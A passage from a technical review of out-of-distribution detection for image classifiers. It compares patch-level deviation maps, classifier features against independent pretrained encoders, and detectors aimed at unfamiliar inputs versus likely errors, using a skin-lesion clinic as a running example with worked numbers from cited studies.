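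PatchCore's developers found the greedy rule far better than random sampling. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022), which mapped deviations in road scenes, found that the choice between them mattered little once the store was large enough. Its method normally kept 100,000 vectors and averaged the distances to the three nearest. Accuracy was still rising at a million vectors, but so was the computation needed for the search. Even with 100,000 vectors, comparing each of 196 patches with every vector takes 19.6 million distance calculations.

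Early layers have finer grids but less information about what an object is, so choosing a layer involves a compromise. The third of four stages worked best in both convolutional networks that Galesso and colleagues tested.

Enlarging the finished grid makes the map look smoother but adds no detail. If the ruler's edge covers only a sliver of a patch, the patch still has one vector, and skin may dominate it. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) enlarges the feature map first and then scores the interpolated vectors. On road images, sevenfold enlargement raised average precision (AP) from 92.1% to 94.8%, and doubling the grid achieved most of that gain. AP is the share of flagged pixels that are truly foreign, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the foreign pixels. Sevenfold enlargement also increased the processing time for an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels from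 1.2 to 4.7 seconds.

### Whether a patch's position should matter

PatchCore ignores position, so a patch in the upper left corner can match a reference from the lower right. This suits dermoscopic images, where a lesion can appear anywhere and at any angle. Ignoring position also makes better use of limited data. With 1,000 training images, PatchCore can compare each patch with up to 196,000 references, while a detector that only compares patches from the same position has 1,000 references per position.

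Matching positions makes more sense when location matters. If someone mirrors a chest X-ray by mistake, most patches may still resemble normal tissue from somewhere in the chest, but they are in the wrong place. PaDiM models normal features separately at each position and could in principle detect this. But if the camera shifts by the width of one patch, a detector that matches positions compares every patch with references for the wrong place.

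The published comparisons use factory photographs. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of product photographs with and without defects, Vojíř and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.979 for PaDiM and 0.991 for PatchCore at recognizing defective images, and 0.975 and 0.981 at recognizing defective pixels. The gap may not be due to position alone, because PaDiM fits a distribution while PatchCore keeps individual vectors. PNI, a later method that uses position and neighboring patches, reaches 0.996 for images and 0.990 for pixels, so position can help. However, the benchmark's makers took these photographs under well-controlled conditions, which favors methods that use position. Someone holding a dermatoscope by hand will not reproduce the same framing each time.

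### Reducing the map to one score

An automatic alarm needs a single number for the whole image, and the way the detector computes it can bring back the problem that the map was meant to solve. Suppose 194 of the 196 patches are at a distance of 0.2 from their nearest references and the two patches that contain the ruler are at 0.9. The mean is

(194 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9) / 196 = 0.207

compared with 0.2 for the same picture without a ruler. Ordinary variation between pictures would easily hide a difference of 0.007. The maximum is 0.9, which makes the ruler obvious.

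The maximum also responds to any single normal patch that happens to look odd. Suppose engineers set a threshold that each normal patch exceeds only 0.1% of the time, and suppose the patches are independent. The probability that at least one of the 196 exceeds it is

1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶ ≈ 0.18

so the detector would flag about 18% of normal images. A road image of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 3,600 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the same calculation gives 97%. To limit false alarms to 5% of images with 196 patches, the rate per patch would have to be about 0.026%.

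Neighboring patches are correlated because they show parts of the same things and their features draw on overlapping areas. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in the same images, and the true share of flagged images is usually below 18%. Engineers can avoid the calculation by taking the highest patch score in each calibration image and setting the threshold so that 5% of those scores exceed it. But that threshold is higher than every patch score in most normal images, so a mildly unusual object will not trigger an alarm.

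Averaging only the highest distances is a compromise. In the ruler example, the mean of the top ten is (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2)/10 = 0.34, which still stands out from 0.2 and depends less on any one patch than the maximum does. Chae and colleagues average the top 0.5%, which is a single patch in a grid of 196, so their rule differs from the maximum only for larger grids.

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch-based detector for scans of tissue slides, which can contain billions of pixels. For each known cancer type, the researchers build a reference vector from one example slide and a set of text descriptions. The detector compares every patch of a new slide with each reference vector, averages the ten highest similarity scores for each type, and treats the slide as familiar if the highest average is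 above a threshold.

This rule makes sense for tissue, because a tumor may occupy a small part of a slide, and the surrounding fat and connective tissue would only dilute the comparison. But it also means that a foreign region may not affect the score. If ten patches look like a typical lung cancer, the score could stay the same even if the rest of the slide contained a second, unknown disease.

Kahya and colleagues also tested a version that represents a whole slide by one vector. With two common lung cancers as the ID classes, this version had an AUROC between 0.951 and 0.988 on eight sets of similar-looking cancers from the breast, colon and pancreas. The patch-based version ranged from 0.812 to 0.965 and did worse on seven of the eight sets. The two versions use different pretrained networks, so the use of patches may not explain the gap, but examining patches separately did not guarantee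 better detection. The study measures how well the detectors recognize foreign slides, not how well they locate the foreign tissue on them. The detectors also use features from general pathology networks rather than the internal features of a diagnostic classifier already in use.

### Detecting an image and locating a region

The strongest evidence for these maps comes from studies of road and factory images. Galesso and colleagues monitor a *segmentation network*, which assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel of a driving scene. They aim to mark objects that belong to none of the classes, such as an animal on the road.

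They compared three scores. The first is the energy score, computed from the network's outputs for each pixel, and the second is the nearest-neighbor distance of each patch. The third is the sum of the two after each is rescaled to a common range using its minimum and maximum on the training images. Each cell of the table gives AP on RoadAnomaly (photographs from the web), then on StreetHazards (computer-generated scenes).

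| Network | Outputs | Neighbors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.6% / 23.9% | 27.8% / 15.3% | 33.6% / 25.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.0% / 15.8% | 40.9% / 20.3% | 46.7% / 26.6% |
| MiT-B2 | 69.6% / 16.1% | 72.6% / 37.3% | 77.9% / 37.4% |
| ViT-S | 56.4% / 18.2% | 79.5% / 45.7% | 79.8% / 43.9% |

Distance alone did worse than the output scores on both sets with ResNet-50, but much better on both with ViT-S, where adding the output scores made little difference. How well local distances work therefore depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. Output scores also tended to rise at class boundaries and on objects far from the camera, where predictions are uncertain but nothing is out of distribution. The combined score had fewer of these false alarms.

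Small objects remained difficult. On a benchmark of lost cargo and other small obstacles, a larger transformer with the combined score had an AP of 62.2%, the highest among methods that used no example anomalies in training. But its false positive rate was 8.9%, compared with 6.6% for the competing method GMMSeg. Galesso and colleagues attribute the weakness to the coarse grid of patches. A map avoids averaging over the whole image but still averages within each cell.

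PixOOD replaces the segmentation network instead of monitoring an existing one. Vojíř and colleagues train a small pixel classifier on patch features from DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained network that they keep frozen. They also condense the training patches for each class into as many as 1,000 representative vectors. Each patch then gets a class score from the classifier and a distance to the nearest representative vector. A model of how these two numbers vary among normal patches converts them into an OOD score.

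On three sets of road images, counting only pixels on the road, the classifier's top probability alone had an AP of 73.9% and the distance alone had 81.1%. The full method reached 94.8%, so the two signals evidently make different mistakes. When the threshold caught 95% of foreign pixels, the full method also flagged 1.6% of normal ones.

When Vojíř and colleagues replaced the representatives with a single mean per class, AP fell from 94.8% to 88.1%. For whole images, distance to a class average often works better than distance to individual neighbors. Patches with the same label vary more, since a car's wheel and windshield share a label but look different. In a skin picture, the center of a mole, its border and the surrounding skin would differ in the same way.

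Maps also let engineers ignore deviations in places that don't matter. One version of PixOOD had an average AP of 87.0% on two benchmarks when only the road was scored and 76.8% when the whole image was. Some of the difference may reflect how rare foreign pixels are in each case, which affects AP. A skin clinic could restrict alarms to the lesion so that a ruler beside it no longer sets one off.

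Detecting an anomalous image and locating the anomalous region need separate measurements, because a detector can recognize a defective product from a few of its most anomalous patches and still outline the defect poorly. Defect inspection shows this most clearly, although it involves no classifier that needs protecting. Chae and colleagues report that PatchCore recognizes defective images on MVTec AD with an AUROC of 0.991, yet its AP for defective pixels is 56.1%. On VisA, another set of product photographs, the figures are 0.951 and 40.1%.

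Pixel-level AUROC can make a map look more precise than it is. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image contains a 500-pixel defect, and the map marks all of it along with 500 normal pixels. These false positives are only 1% of the 49,676 normal pixels, so they hardly affect AUROC. But they make up half of the highlighted area, which lowers average precision (AP).

### Regions that match by accident

PatchCore classifies a patch as normal if it lies close to a single stored vector. Chae and colleagues argue that this is too lenient, because a defect can lie near one reference without resembling the other normal patches nearby in feature space. They call this a *false-normal match*. The opposite error, in which a normal patch looks foreign, occurs when the reference set is incomplete and contains nothing like it.

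Their method, ProCon, checks whether the nearby references as a group can reproduce the patch. It finds the five nearest references m₁ to m₅ and gives each a weight proportional to

exp(−‖z − m_j‖² / τ)

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. After scaling the weights to add up to one, it takes the weighted average of the references, ẑ. The score is the remaining distance, ‖z − ẑ‖.

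In a simplified example with two features, a patch lies at (0, 0) and its nearest reference at (0.2, 0), so PatchCore gives it a score of 0.2. With τ = 1, the nearest reference gets 40% of the weight and the other four, each at distance 1, share 60%. If those four all lie at (1, 0), the weighted average is at about (0.68, 0), and ProCon gives the patch a score of 0.68. If they instead surround the patch at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their contributions cancel, the average is at about (0.08, 0), and the score is 0.08. PatchCore's score is 0.2 in both cases, although only the second patch lies among the references.

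ProCon also repeats the calculation with five differently thinned memories and takes the median, so that one unlucky reference matters less. It then averages the results from four network layers. Its AUROC for detecting defective images was 0.998 on MVTec AD and 0.992 on VisA, compared with 0.991 and 0.951 for PatchCore. The PatchCore results come from earlier publications, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the new score, but Chae and colleagues also ran controlled ablations and attribute the gains to the score. All of these tests involve product defects, and false-normal matches may be more or less common in medical images.

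A map can also miss an abnormal arrangement of normal parts. Vojíř and colleagues found that PixOOD misses two switched cables and a pill with no label, because every patch looks plausible alone. Position-matched references might reveal the missing label if the pill always lay the same way up. In the skin clinic, a similar case would be a growth that resembles an ordinary mole on one side and a keratosis on the other. Both halves would have close references even if the training set contained no such lesion. Features computed from a wide area of the image may reflect the unusual combination, but the nearest-neighbor calculation doesn't guarantee that they will.

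### Whether the deviating region caused the answer

A deviation map shows where an image differs from the references. The bright region may be unrelated to the classifier's answer, although a reviewer can easily mistake it for the reason. The classifier might ignore a ruler that the map highlights, or it might have learned to rely on something familiar that the map doesn't highlight.

Backgrounds are a common example of the latter. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers respond strongly to the flowers and branches around butterflies and birds. A picture of an unknown species on a similar branch can then be mistaken for in-distribution. A map of that picture would show the branch as dark because it has close references, even though the branch contributes to the error.

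Ye and colleagues find background regions by applying the classifier's last layer to each cell of the feature map separately. They treat a cell as background if the probability predicted there for the image's correct class is very low (below 1% for CIFAR-100). They then retrain the network to respond less strongly to those cells. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 69.4% to 35.2%. These figures measure detection of whole images rather than regions. The method also changes the network's weights, so it can't be used on a frozen classifier.

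Applying the last layer to each cell requires no retraining, however, and it can help to interpret a map. In a network that averages its cells and then applies one linear layer, the order of the two operations doesn't matter. If z_j is the feature vector of cell j, and w_k and b_k are the weights and constant for class k, the logit of class k is

w_k · (average of z_j) + b_k = average of (w_k · z_j + b_k)

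so each logit is exactly the average of 49 regional logits. Suppose the software calls the mole beside the ruler a melanoma, with logits of 4 for melanoma and 1 for mole. The margin of 3 is also an average over the cells. If it is about 3 everywhere, leaving out the five ruler cells changes nothing. But if it is 30 in each ruler cell, it must average about −0.07 in the other 44, and without the ruler cells the answer would be a mole. The deviation map could look the same in both cases.

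This calculation only partly tests whether the ruler is the cause, because each cell also depends on its surroundings, so the ruler may have changed the features of the skin next to it. Covering the ruler and rerunning the classifier is a more direct test, although the training images may not have included covered areas like that either.

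## Whether the classifier's own features are good enough for detection

Most of the detectors described so far use features or outputs that the classifier already computes. Some researchers argue that a network trained only to separate its classes discards much of the evidence a detector needs, so the detector should use an independent encoder. Others argue that only the classifier's own features show how it processes an image, and that an independent encoder may react to differences that don't affect the classifier's prediction.

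The choice of features also affects who can build the detector. A hospital whose diagnostic software returns only a prediction can't access the classifier's feature vectors, but it can run a second network on the same images.

### Two images with identical features

Suppose three measurements describe a lesion: how irregular its border is, how varied its colors are, and whether it has branching blood vessels. A melanoma has the measurements (0.9, 0.8, 0) and a basal cell carcinoma has (0.9, 0.8, 1). Branching vessels are a typical sign of this carcinoma, but they may do little to separate melanomas, moles and keratoses, so training can produce a network that ignores them. If the network's two features are the sum and the difference of the first two measurements, both images have the feature vector (1.7, 0.1).

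When the classifier gives the carcinoma and melanoma images the same feature vector, their logits and their distances from the training images are also identical. A detector that uses only this vector can't flag the carcinoma without also flagging the melanoma. An encoder that preserves all three measurements places the two images a distance of 1 apart.

An encoder can fail in the same way. Suppose grain from a camera sensor changes the classifier's answer for a melanoma to "mole". If the encoder's developers trained it to give grainy and clean versions of a photo the same features, a detector that uses those features gives both versions the same score, even though the classifier is wrong about the grainy one.

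Real networks rarely discard a property completely. In practice, detection depends on how much of the evidence remains and whether a detector can find it without examples of OOD images.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Distance-based detectors measure whether the image's features are unusual, and output-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels fits. Li and colleagues consider this a basic flaw that a better formula can't fix.

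Ideally, a detector would use the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

which compares how probable image x is under the two distributions. ID images give information only about the denominator. Suppose one number describes each image, and its distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1, centered on 0 for ID images and on 2 for OOD images. The values −2 and 2 are equally improbable among ID images, with a density of 0.054. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so only the value 2 is good evidence of an OOD image. A detector that knows only the ID distribution can't tell the two apart. This difficulty affects every detector built from ID images alone, including one that uses an independent encoder.

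In a simple experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then showed it pictures of dogs. The network classified the three classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for the cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Researchers estimated the best detection that ImageNet classifiers' features would allow. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the feature vectors of both ID and OOD images and tested it on other images from the same sets. A real detector has no such OOD examples. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as *irreducible error*, meaning that no detector using those features could avoid it. The oracle's AUROC was clearly below 1 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes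 are not among the classifier's 1,000.

A linear oracle doesn't establish a true limit on detection, because a nonlinear detector can do better with the same features. Suppose one feature is −1 for half of the ID images and +1 for the other half, while every OOD image has the value 0. A linear classifier can only rank images by this feature's value, so its AUROC is 0.5. Nearest-neighbor distance separates the two groups perfectly, since it is 0 for every ID image and 1 for every OOD image. The oracle's estimate of the limit may still be reasonable for real networks, since the best of six standard detectors consistently did worse than the oracle.

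Much of the remaining error occurs because the useful evidence in the features is mixed with many irrelevant differences. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose which principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 0.10 on average. The best components for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so engineers who have only ID images can't pick them in advance.

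Output-based detectors also struggle with ambiguous ID images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes the classifier unsure even though the content is familiar. Output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the top probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

The evidence shows that a classifier can lack the features a detector needs, especially when it has few classes. The skin classifier has only three, so it has to learn far fewer distinctions than a network with 1,000. Supervised features may still be useful, since a detector that misses many OOD images can catch others.

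A larger or more general encoder does not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tested the largest version of DINOv2, the general-purpose network used in PixOOD, and the linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. In a comparison of 54 networks covering nine types of architecture and six pretraining schemes, detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but among the most accurate networks, results varied more and depended heavily on the pretraining data.

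AUROC was much higher for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD photographs. These networks had already trained on the classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar. A pretrained encoder's score on a public benchmark may therefore overstate how well it would flag a disease absent from its training images.

### What training on a single domain removes

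The training images of a skin classifier have much more in common than those in ImageNet, because they all show skin through the same kind of instrument. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) call such a training set *single-domain* in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They argue that training on one leads to *Domain-Sensitivity Collapse*, in which the classifier nearly stops responding to the properties that distinguish images in its domain from other images.

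A linear model shows why. Let each training image be

x = y·a + s

where y is the class (−1 or +1), a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is everything unrelated to the class. A network computes features z = Ax and classifies them with a weight vector w. Training minimizes

average of log(1 + exp(−y w·Ax)) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²)

The first term rewards correct answers and the second penalizes large weights. Responding to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving the answers, so the best A responds only to a. If an OOD image differs from an ID image by δ perpendicular to a, their features differ by Aδ = 0. For example, when a = (1, 0), the images (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same features.

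Deep networks are not linear, so Yang, Kar and colleagues measured how far their features had collapsed. They used the *effective rank*,

r = exp(−Σ q_i log q_i)

where q_i is the share of the total variance along principal direction i. Two directions with equal variance give r = 2, but if one has 99% of the variance, r is only 1.06. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and food photographs. In six of the eight, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although each feature vector contains 2,048 numbers. It stayed much higher for photographs of rocks and waste, which vary a great deal within each class.

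They also prove a bound on how well distance-based detection can work in this situation. If ID and OOD features both lie almost entirely in the few directions that separate the classes and occupy similar positions there, their nearest-neighbor scores must have similar distributions.

The Mahalanobis score could in principle still use a small deviation in another direction, because it divides the squared deviation by the variance in that direction. If ID images have a variance of 0.0001 there, a deviation of 0.05 adds 0.05²/0.0001 = 25 to the squared distance. But engineers often add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds only about 0.25.

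The collapse is incomplete in practice. In 38 of 40 data splits, OOD features had more energy outside the main directions than ID features did, so the features kept some information useful for detection. This may be why the Mahalanobis score did better than nearest neighbors and the energy score on images from other domains.

Yang, Kar and colleagues held back about a third of each dataset's classes to test detection of new classes in the same domain. They treat OOD images as the positive class, so FPR95 in the table is the share of ID images that raise false alarms.

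| Features and score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier, energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 classifier, nearest neighbors | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 classifier, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned as the classifier, Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 left unchanged, Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same architecture, initial weights and detector. Training DINOv2 further on the classification task made its features worse for detecting images from other domains, where false alarms rose from 1.1% to 22.3%, but better for detecting new classes, where they fell from 81.2% to 68.3%. For the skin clinic, this suggests that an unchanged general encoder would easily detect a photo of a parking lot but might do worse than the classifier's own features on a carcinoma.

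As a remedy, Yang, Kar and colleagues remove from DINOv2's features the directions that separate the class means, then train the classifier to predict what remains while it learns its labels. For the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50, this lowered false alarms from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes. The method changes the classifier's weights, so it doesn't suit a frozen one. Engineers can still compute the effective rank of a frozen classifier's stored features, and a value close to the number of classes would be a reason to test an independent encoder.

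A change in training can make detection worse. Supervised contrastive training gave Sun and colleagues their best ImageNet results, but it raised the nearest-neighbor score's false alarm rate for other domains from 35.0% to 44.4%.

### How an artifact's color affects detection

A classifier's features can also make some foreign objects easier to detect than others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that most detectors were better at detecting a foreign object when its color resembled that of the region the classifier uses for its answer. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

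They tested this on skin images very similar to those in the clinic example. They trained ResNet-18 networks to separate malignant from benign lesions, using 25,266 images without rulers, ink marks or color charts. The OOD images contained ink or a color chart, and they sorted these artifacts by how close their color was to the average lesion color, a reddish brown. They counted red ink and red, orange or yellow charts as similar, and green, purple or black ink and green, blue, black or gray charts as dissimilar.

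Of the 40 detectors tested, 17, including nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distance, used features from the classifier's hidden layers. Their average AUROC was 0.071 lower for dissimilar artifacts than for similar ones. The average drop was 0.015 for 13 detectors that used the classifier's outputs or final feature vector. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

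Artifacts of different colors might also differ in size or position, so Anthony and colleagues recolored the charts without changing their texture. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average lesion color. Nearly every detector then did better on the charts that had originally been unlike the lesions in color, which suggests that color was the cause.

An experiment with chest X-rays tested the role of the classifier's training more directly. The researchers trained one group of networks to recognize enlarged hearts in ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another on versions with darkened hearts. They then added squares of varying brightness, each covering 1% of the image. For the networks trained on ordinary X-rays, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For those trained on darkened hearts,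 it was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. Both groups were tested with the same squares, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that artifact colors mostly affect features that already vary a lot among training images, and that the Mahalanobis score gives these features little weight. When they used the charts to identify the five directions most sensitive to color and removed them, the gap between red and other inks shrank for several detectors. This fix leaves the classifier unchanged but requires examples of artifacts in different colors. Training with strong color changes was less reliable and lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

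Output-based detectors had a smaller drop, but they aren't the better choice, because on charts with dissimilar colors the best one had an AUROC of only 0.765, compared with 0.955 for the best hidden-layer detector. The missed artifacts also matter for diagnosis, because accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for images with purple ink than for ordinary ones.

The study also doesn't establish that an independent encoder would avoid the effect. Five detectors that didn't use the classifier lost 0.068 on average, although results varied widely and one based on a diffusion model had no drop on any of the three skin-image tests. Anthony and colleagues excluded large pretrained encoders such as CLIP because their training data might have included the test images.

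### Evidence for independent encoders

The most extensive test of encoders as monitors comes from driving. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, computed features of ordinary street scenes with four families of pretrained encoders and modeled their distribution in five ways. The most successful was often a *normalizing flow*, a network that learns a reversible mapping g from feature vectors f to a standard Gaussian. The density of a new feature vector is then

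p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J|

where N is the standard Gaussian density and the determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much the mapping stretches or compresses the space. A low density indicates an unusual image.

The table gives FPR95 for lost cargo on real roads, objects inserted by software, artificial fog and artificial rain. Grounding DINO is an encoder from a network that finds objects described in words. GradNorm is a detector that uses the size of the network's gradients.

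| Features and score | Lost cargo | Inserted objects | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network, energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbors | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Segmentation network, GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet-trained Swin-B, flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

A flow fitted to Grounding DINO's features did far better than the segmentation network's energy and nearest-neighbor scores. But Keser and colleagues didn't fit a flow to the segmentation network's own features, so the improvement could come from the features, the score, or both. The segmentation network also labels pixels, so the results may not carry over to a classifier that labels whole images. GradNorm's results for fog and rain show that a task network can contain strong evidence of some shifts.

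The two Swin-B rows are a better test of pretraining because they use the same type of architecture and the same score. Broader pretraining helped with all four shifts, most of all with inserted objects. But it did worse on fog with a ResNet-50 and a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes the features as several overlapping Gaussian groups. FPR95 was 28% with ImageNet pretraining and 47% with a foundation model.

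Success also depended on pairing the right encoder with the right scoring method. For inserted objects, Grounding DINO had an FPR95 of 2% with the flow but 83% with average similarity to the training images. In the same fog where Grounding DINO reached 0%, the largest DINOv2 encoder with a flow had 54%. An engineer without examples of the shifts to come would have had no obvious way to choose the best pair.

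Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, report that this choice matters less as encoders improve. They tested 59 combinations of pretrained networks and tasks in vision and language with two detectors that need no class labels. One is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all ID images. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

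T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s(z) is the gradient of the log density at feature vector z, and κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves there. For a standard Gaussian with 100 features, T is the squared length of z divided by 100. Typical vectors have a length of about 10, so T is about 1. A vector of length 20 gives 4, and one at the exact center gives 0, which is also unusual even though the density is highest there. The detector flags values of T that are rare among ID images.

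The better detector varied by dataset when the encoder was small or older. Both detectors improved with larger encoders, and the gap between them nearly disappeared. ReSCOPED distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.943 using features from a frozen DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2. This was close to earlier results from transformers fine-tuned with labels.

On single-domain data, by contrast, an unchanged DINOv2 had an AUROC of only 0.623 for new classes. The encoders, scores, and images all differ between the two results. CIFAR contains everyday animals and vehicles, which are common in the photographs used for pretraining, whereas the difference between two kinds of kidney tissue is more specialized. The CIFAR result is therefore weak evidence that a general encoder would recognize an unfamiliar skin cancer.

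Barkley and colleagues also build their detectors on the features of a frozen pretrained model that already performs the main task, rather than on those of a separate monitor. If a skin classifier consists of a frozen DINOv3 with a small trained layer on top, its own features are the general-purpose ones, and the dispute over which features to use largely disappears. To adopt this design, a hospital would have to replace its existing classifier.

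### What an encoder misses and what it costs

An encoder may be highly sensitive to changes that the classifier handles well, such as different colors in photos from a new camera. If these changes often triggered alarms, many patients would be sent to a dermatologist unnecessarily.

Keser and colleagues provide some evidence that an encoder's alarms are nevertheless relevant to the task. They applied segmentation networks trained on German street scenes to images of Indian roads and kept only the 25% that the encoder scored as most familiar. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%, and average accuracy per class rose from 62.8% to 65.2%. These gains are modest given that three quarters of the images were discarded, so many of the discarded images may have been no harder than those kept.

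Encoders can also miss what the classifier misses, as DINOv2's difficulty with new classes shows. An encoder trained on medical images may do better. Kahya and colleagues tested a slide-level detector that used a general pathology network, and it did well on similar-looking cancers from other organs. Developers would still need to check that the encoder preserves the details that distinguish the diseases at a particular clinic.

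Running an independent encoder requires extra computation and a second set of stored features. Barkley and colleagues measured an added delay of only 5.4 milliseconds for ReSCOPED, but they measured it on a language model that was already running. A separate encoder would add the time it takes to process the image. In a medical product, the manufacturer would also have to validate the encoder and control any updates to it.

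Using both kinds of features could cover more shifts but would also cause more false alarms. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of ID images, together they flag 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. To stay at 5% overall, each could flag only about 2.5%, so each would miss more OOD images.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Yang, Kar and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by applying the same score to a classifier's features and to those of an unchanged encoder. But all their OOD images show something the classifier has no label for, so every alarm on them is justified. Their experiment can't show how often an encoder rejects images the classifier would have diagnosed correctly.

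A decisive test for the skin classifier would have five parts:

1. Freeze the classifier and choose several encoders, including a medical one, whose pretraining images contain none of the test diseases.
2. Give every set of features the same reference set, calibration set and detectors, and set each threshold to flag 5% of ID images.
3. Test new diseases, known diseases photographed with new cameras, lesions beside artifacts of different colors, and pictures that don't show skin.
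4. Record whether the classifier's answer is correct for every image of a known disease.
5. Train a flexible oracle on each set of features to separate ID images from some of the new diseases, and test it on other images of the same diseases.

The oracle would help show whether the classifier's features lack the evidence needed for detection or the detectors fail to use it. If the oracle separated carcinomas from melanomas with an encoder's features but not with the classifier's, the classifier would probably have discarded the necessary information, and a better distance formula wouldn't help. If it separated them equally well with both, the classifier's features would be adequate, and researchers should look for a better score.

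The photographs from new cameras would test the opposing view. If the encoder flagged many correctly diagnosed melanomas while the classifier's features mainly flagged misdiagnosed ones, the clinic would have good reason to keep the classifier's features for detecting shifts caused by new cameras, even if it needed an encoder to catch new diseases.

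## Whether to flag unfamiliar inputs or likely errors

Researchers disagree about which images a detector should flag. Some want it to flag only images of new classes. Others, including many safety engineers, want it to flag images whenever conditions differ from those in which developers validated the system. A third group wants it to flag any image the classifier is likely to get wrong, familiar or not.

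### The case for each target

Images of new classes are the least controversial inputs to flag, because the classifier cannot label them correctly. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), whose case study sorts monuments by style, treats changed conditions mainly as a problem of generalization and new classes as requiring a way to reject the image. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise defines OOD detection as finding semantic shift. On this view, developers should handle a new camera by training on images from more cameras, not by rejecting patients' images. If the classifier is frozen, they have to do this training before deployment.

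Safety engineers who want to flag every departure from validated conditions argue that a manufacturer knows the classifier's error rate only for the cameras it tested. It can only guess the rate for any other camera, even if the classifier's first few predictions are correct.

The argument for flagging likely errors is that wrong answers harm patients, while an unfamiliar image does no harm if the classifier gets it right. A misdiagnosed mole needs a dermatologist's attention even if the photo looks exactly like the training images.

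### A thousand images

Suppose the skin classifier receives 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. It misclassifies 40 of the familiar images and 30 of the unfamiliar ones, so its error rate is 70/1,000, or 7.0%.

A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 100 unfamiliar images out of 1,000. This catches 30 of the classifier's 70 errors but also rejects 70 correct answers. The other 40 errors remain among the 900 accepted images, an error rate of 4.4%. Rejecting 100 images at random would catch only about 7 errors and leave the rate at 7.0%, so the detector is useful. But it misses more than half of the errors, and better OOD detection wouldn't catch them because they are on familiar images.

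Since the classifier gets 70 of the unfamiliar images right, most of them must show known classes. Suppose 20 show carcinomas and 80 show known lesions photographed with a new camera, and the classifier misdiagnoses all 20 carcinomas and 10 of the known lesions. The table compares perfect detectors for each target.

| Target | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
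|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5.1% |
| All unfamiliar images | 100 | 30 | 70 | 4.4% |
| All errors | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0% |

Nobody can build the detector in the last row, because it would need information about skin lesions that the classifier lacks. But in this example, an error detector that is far from perfect can still outperform a perfect OOD detector. If it caught half of the errors and also rejected 45 correct answers, 35 errors would remain among 920 accepted images, an error rate of 3.8%.

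The result depends on what the unfamiliar images show. If all 100 showed new diseases, the classifier would make 140 errors, and a perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of them without rejecting any correct answers. The error rate would fall from 14.0% to 4.4%.

### Inputs outside the model's scope

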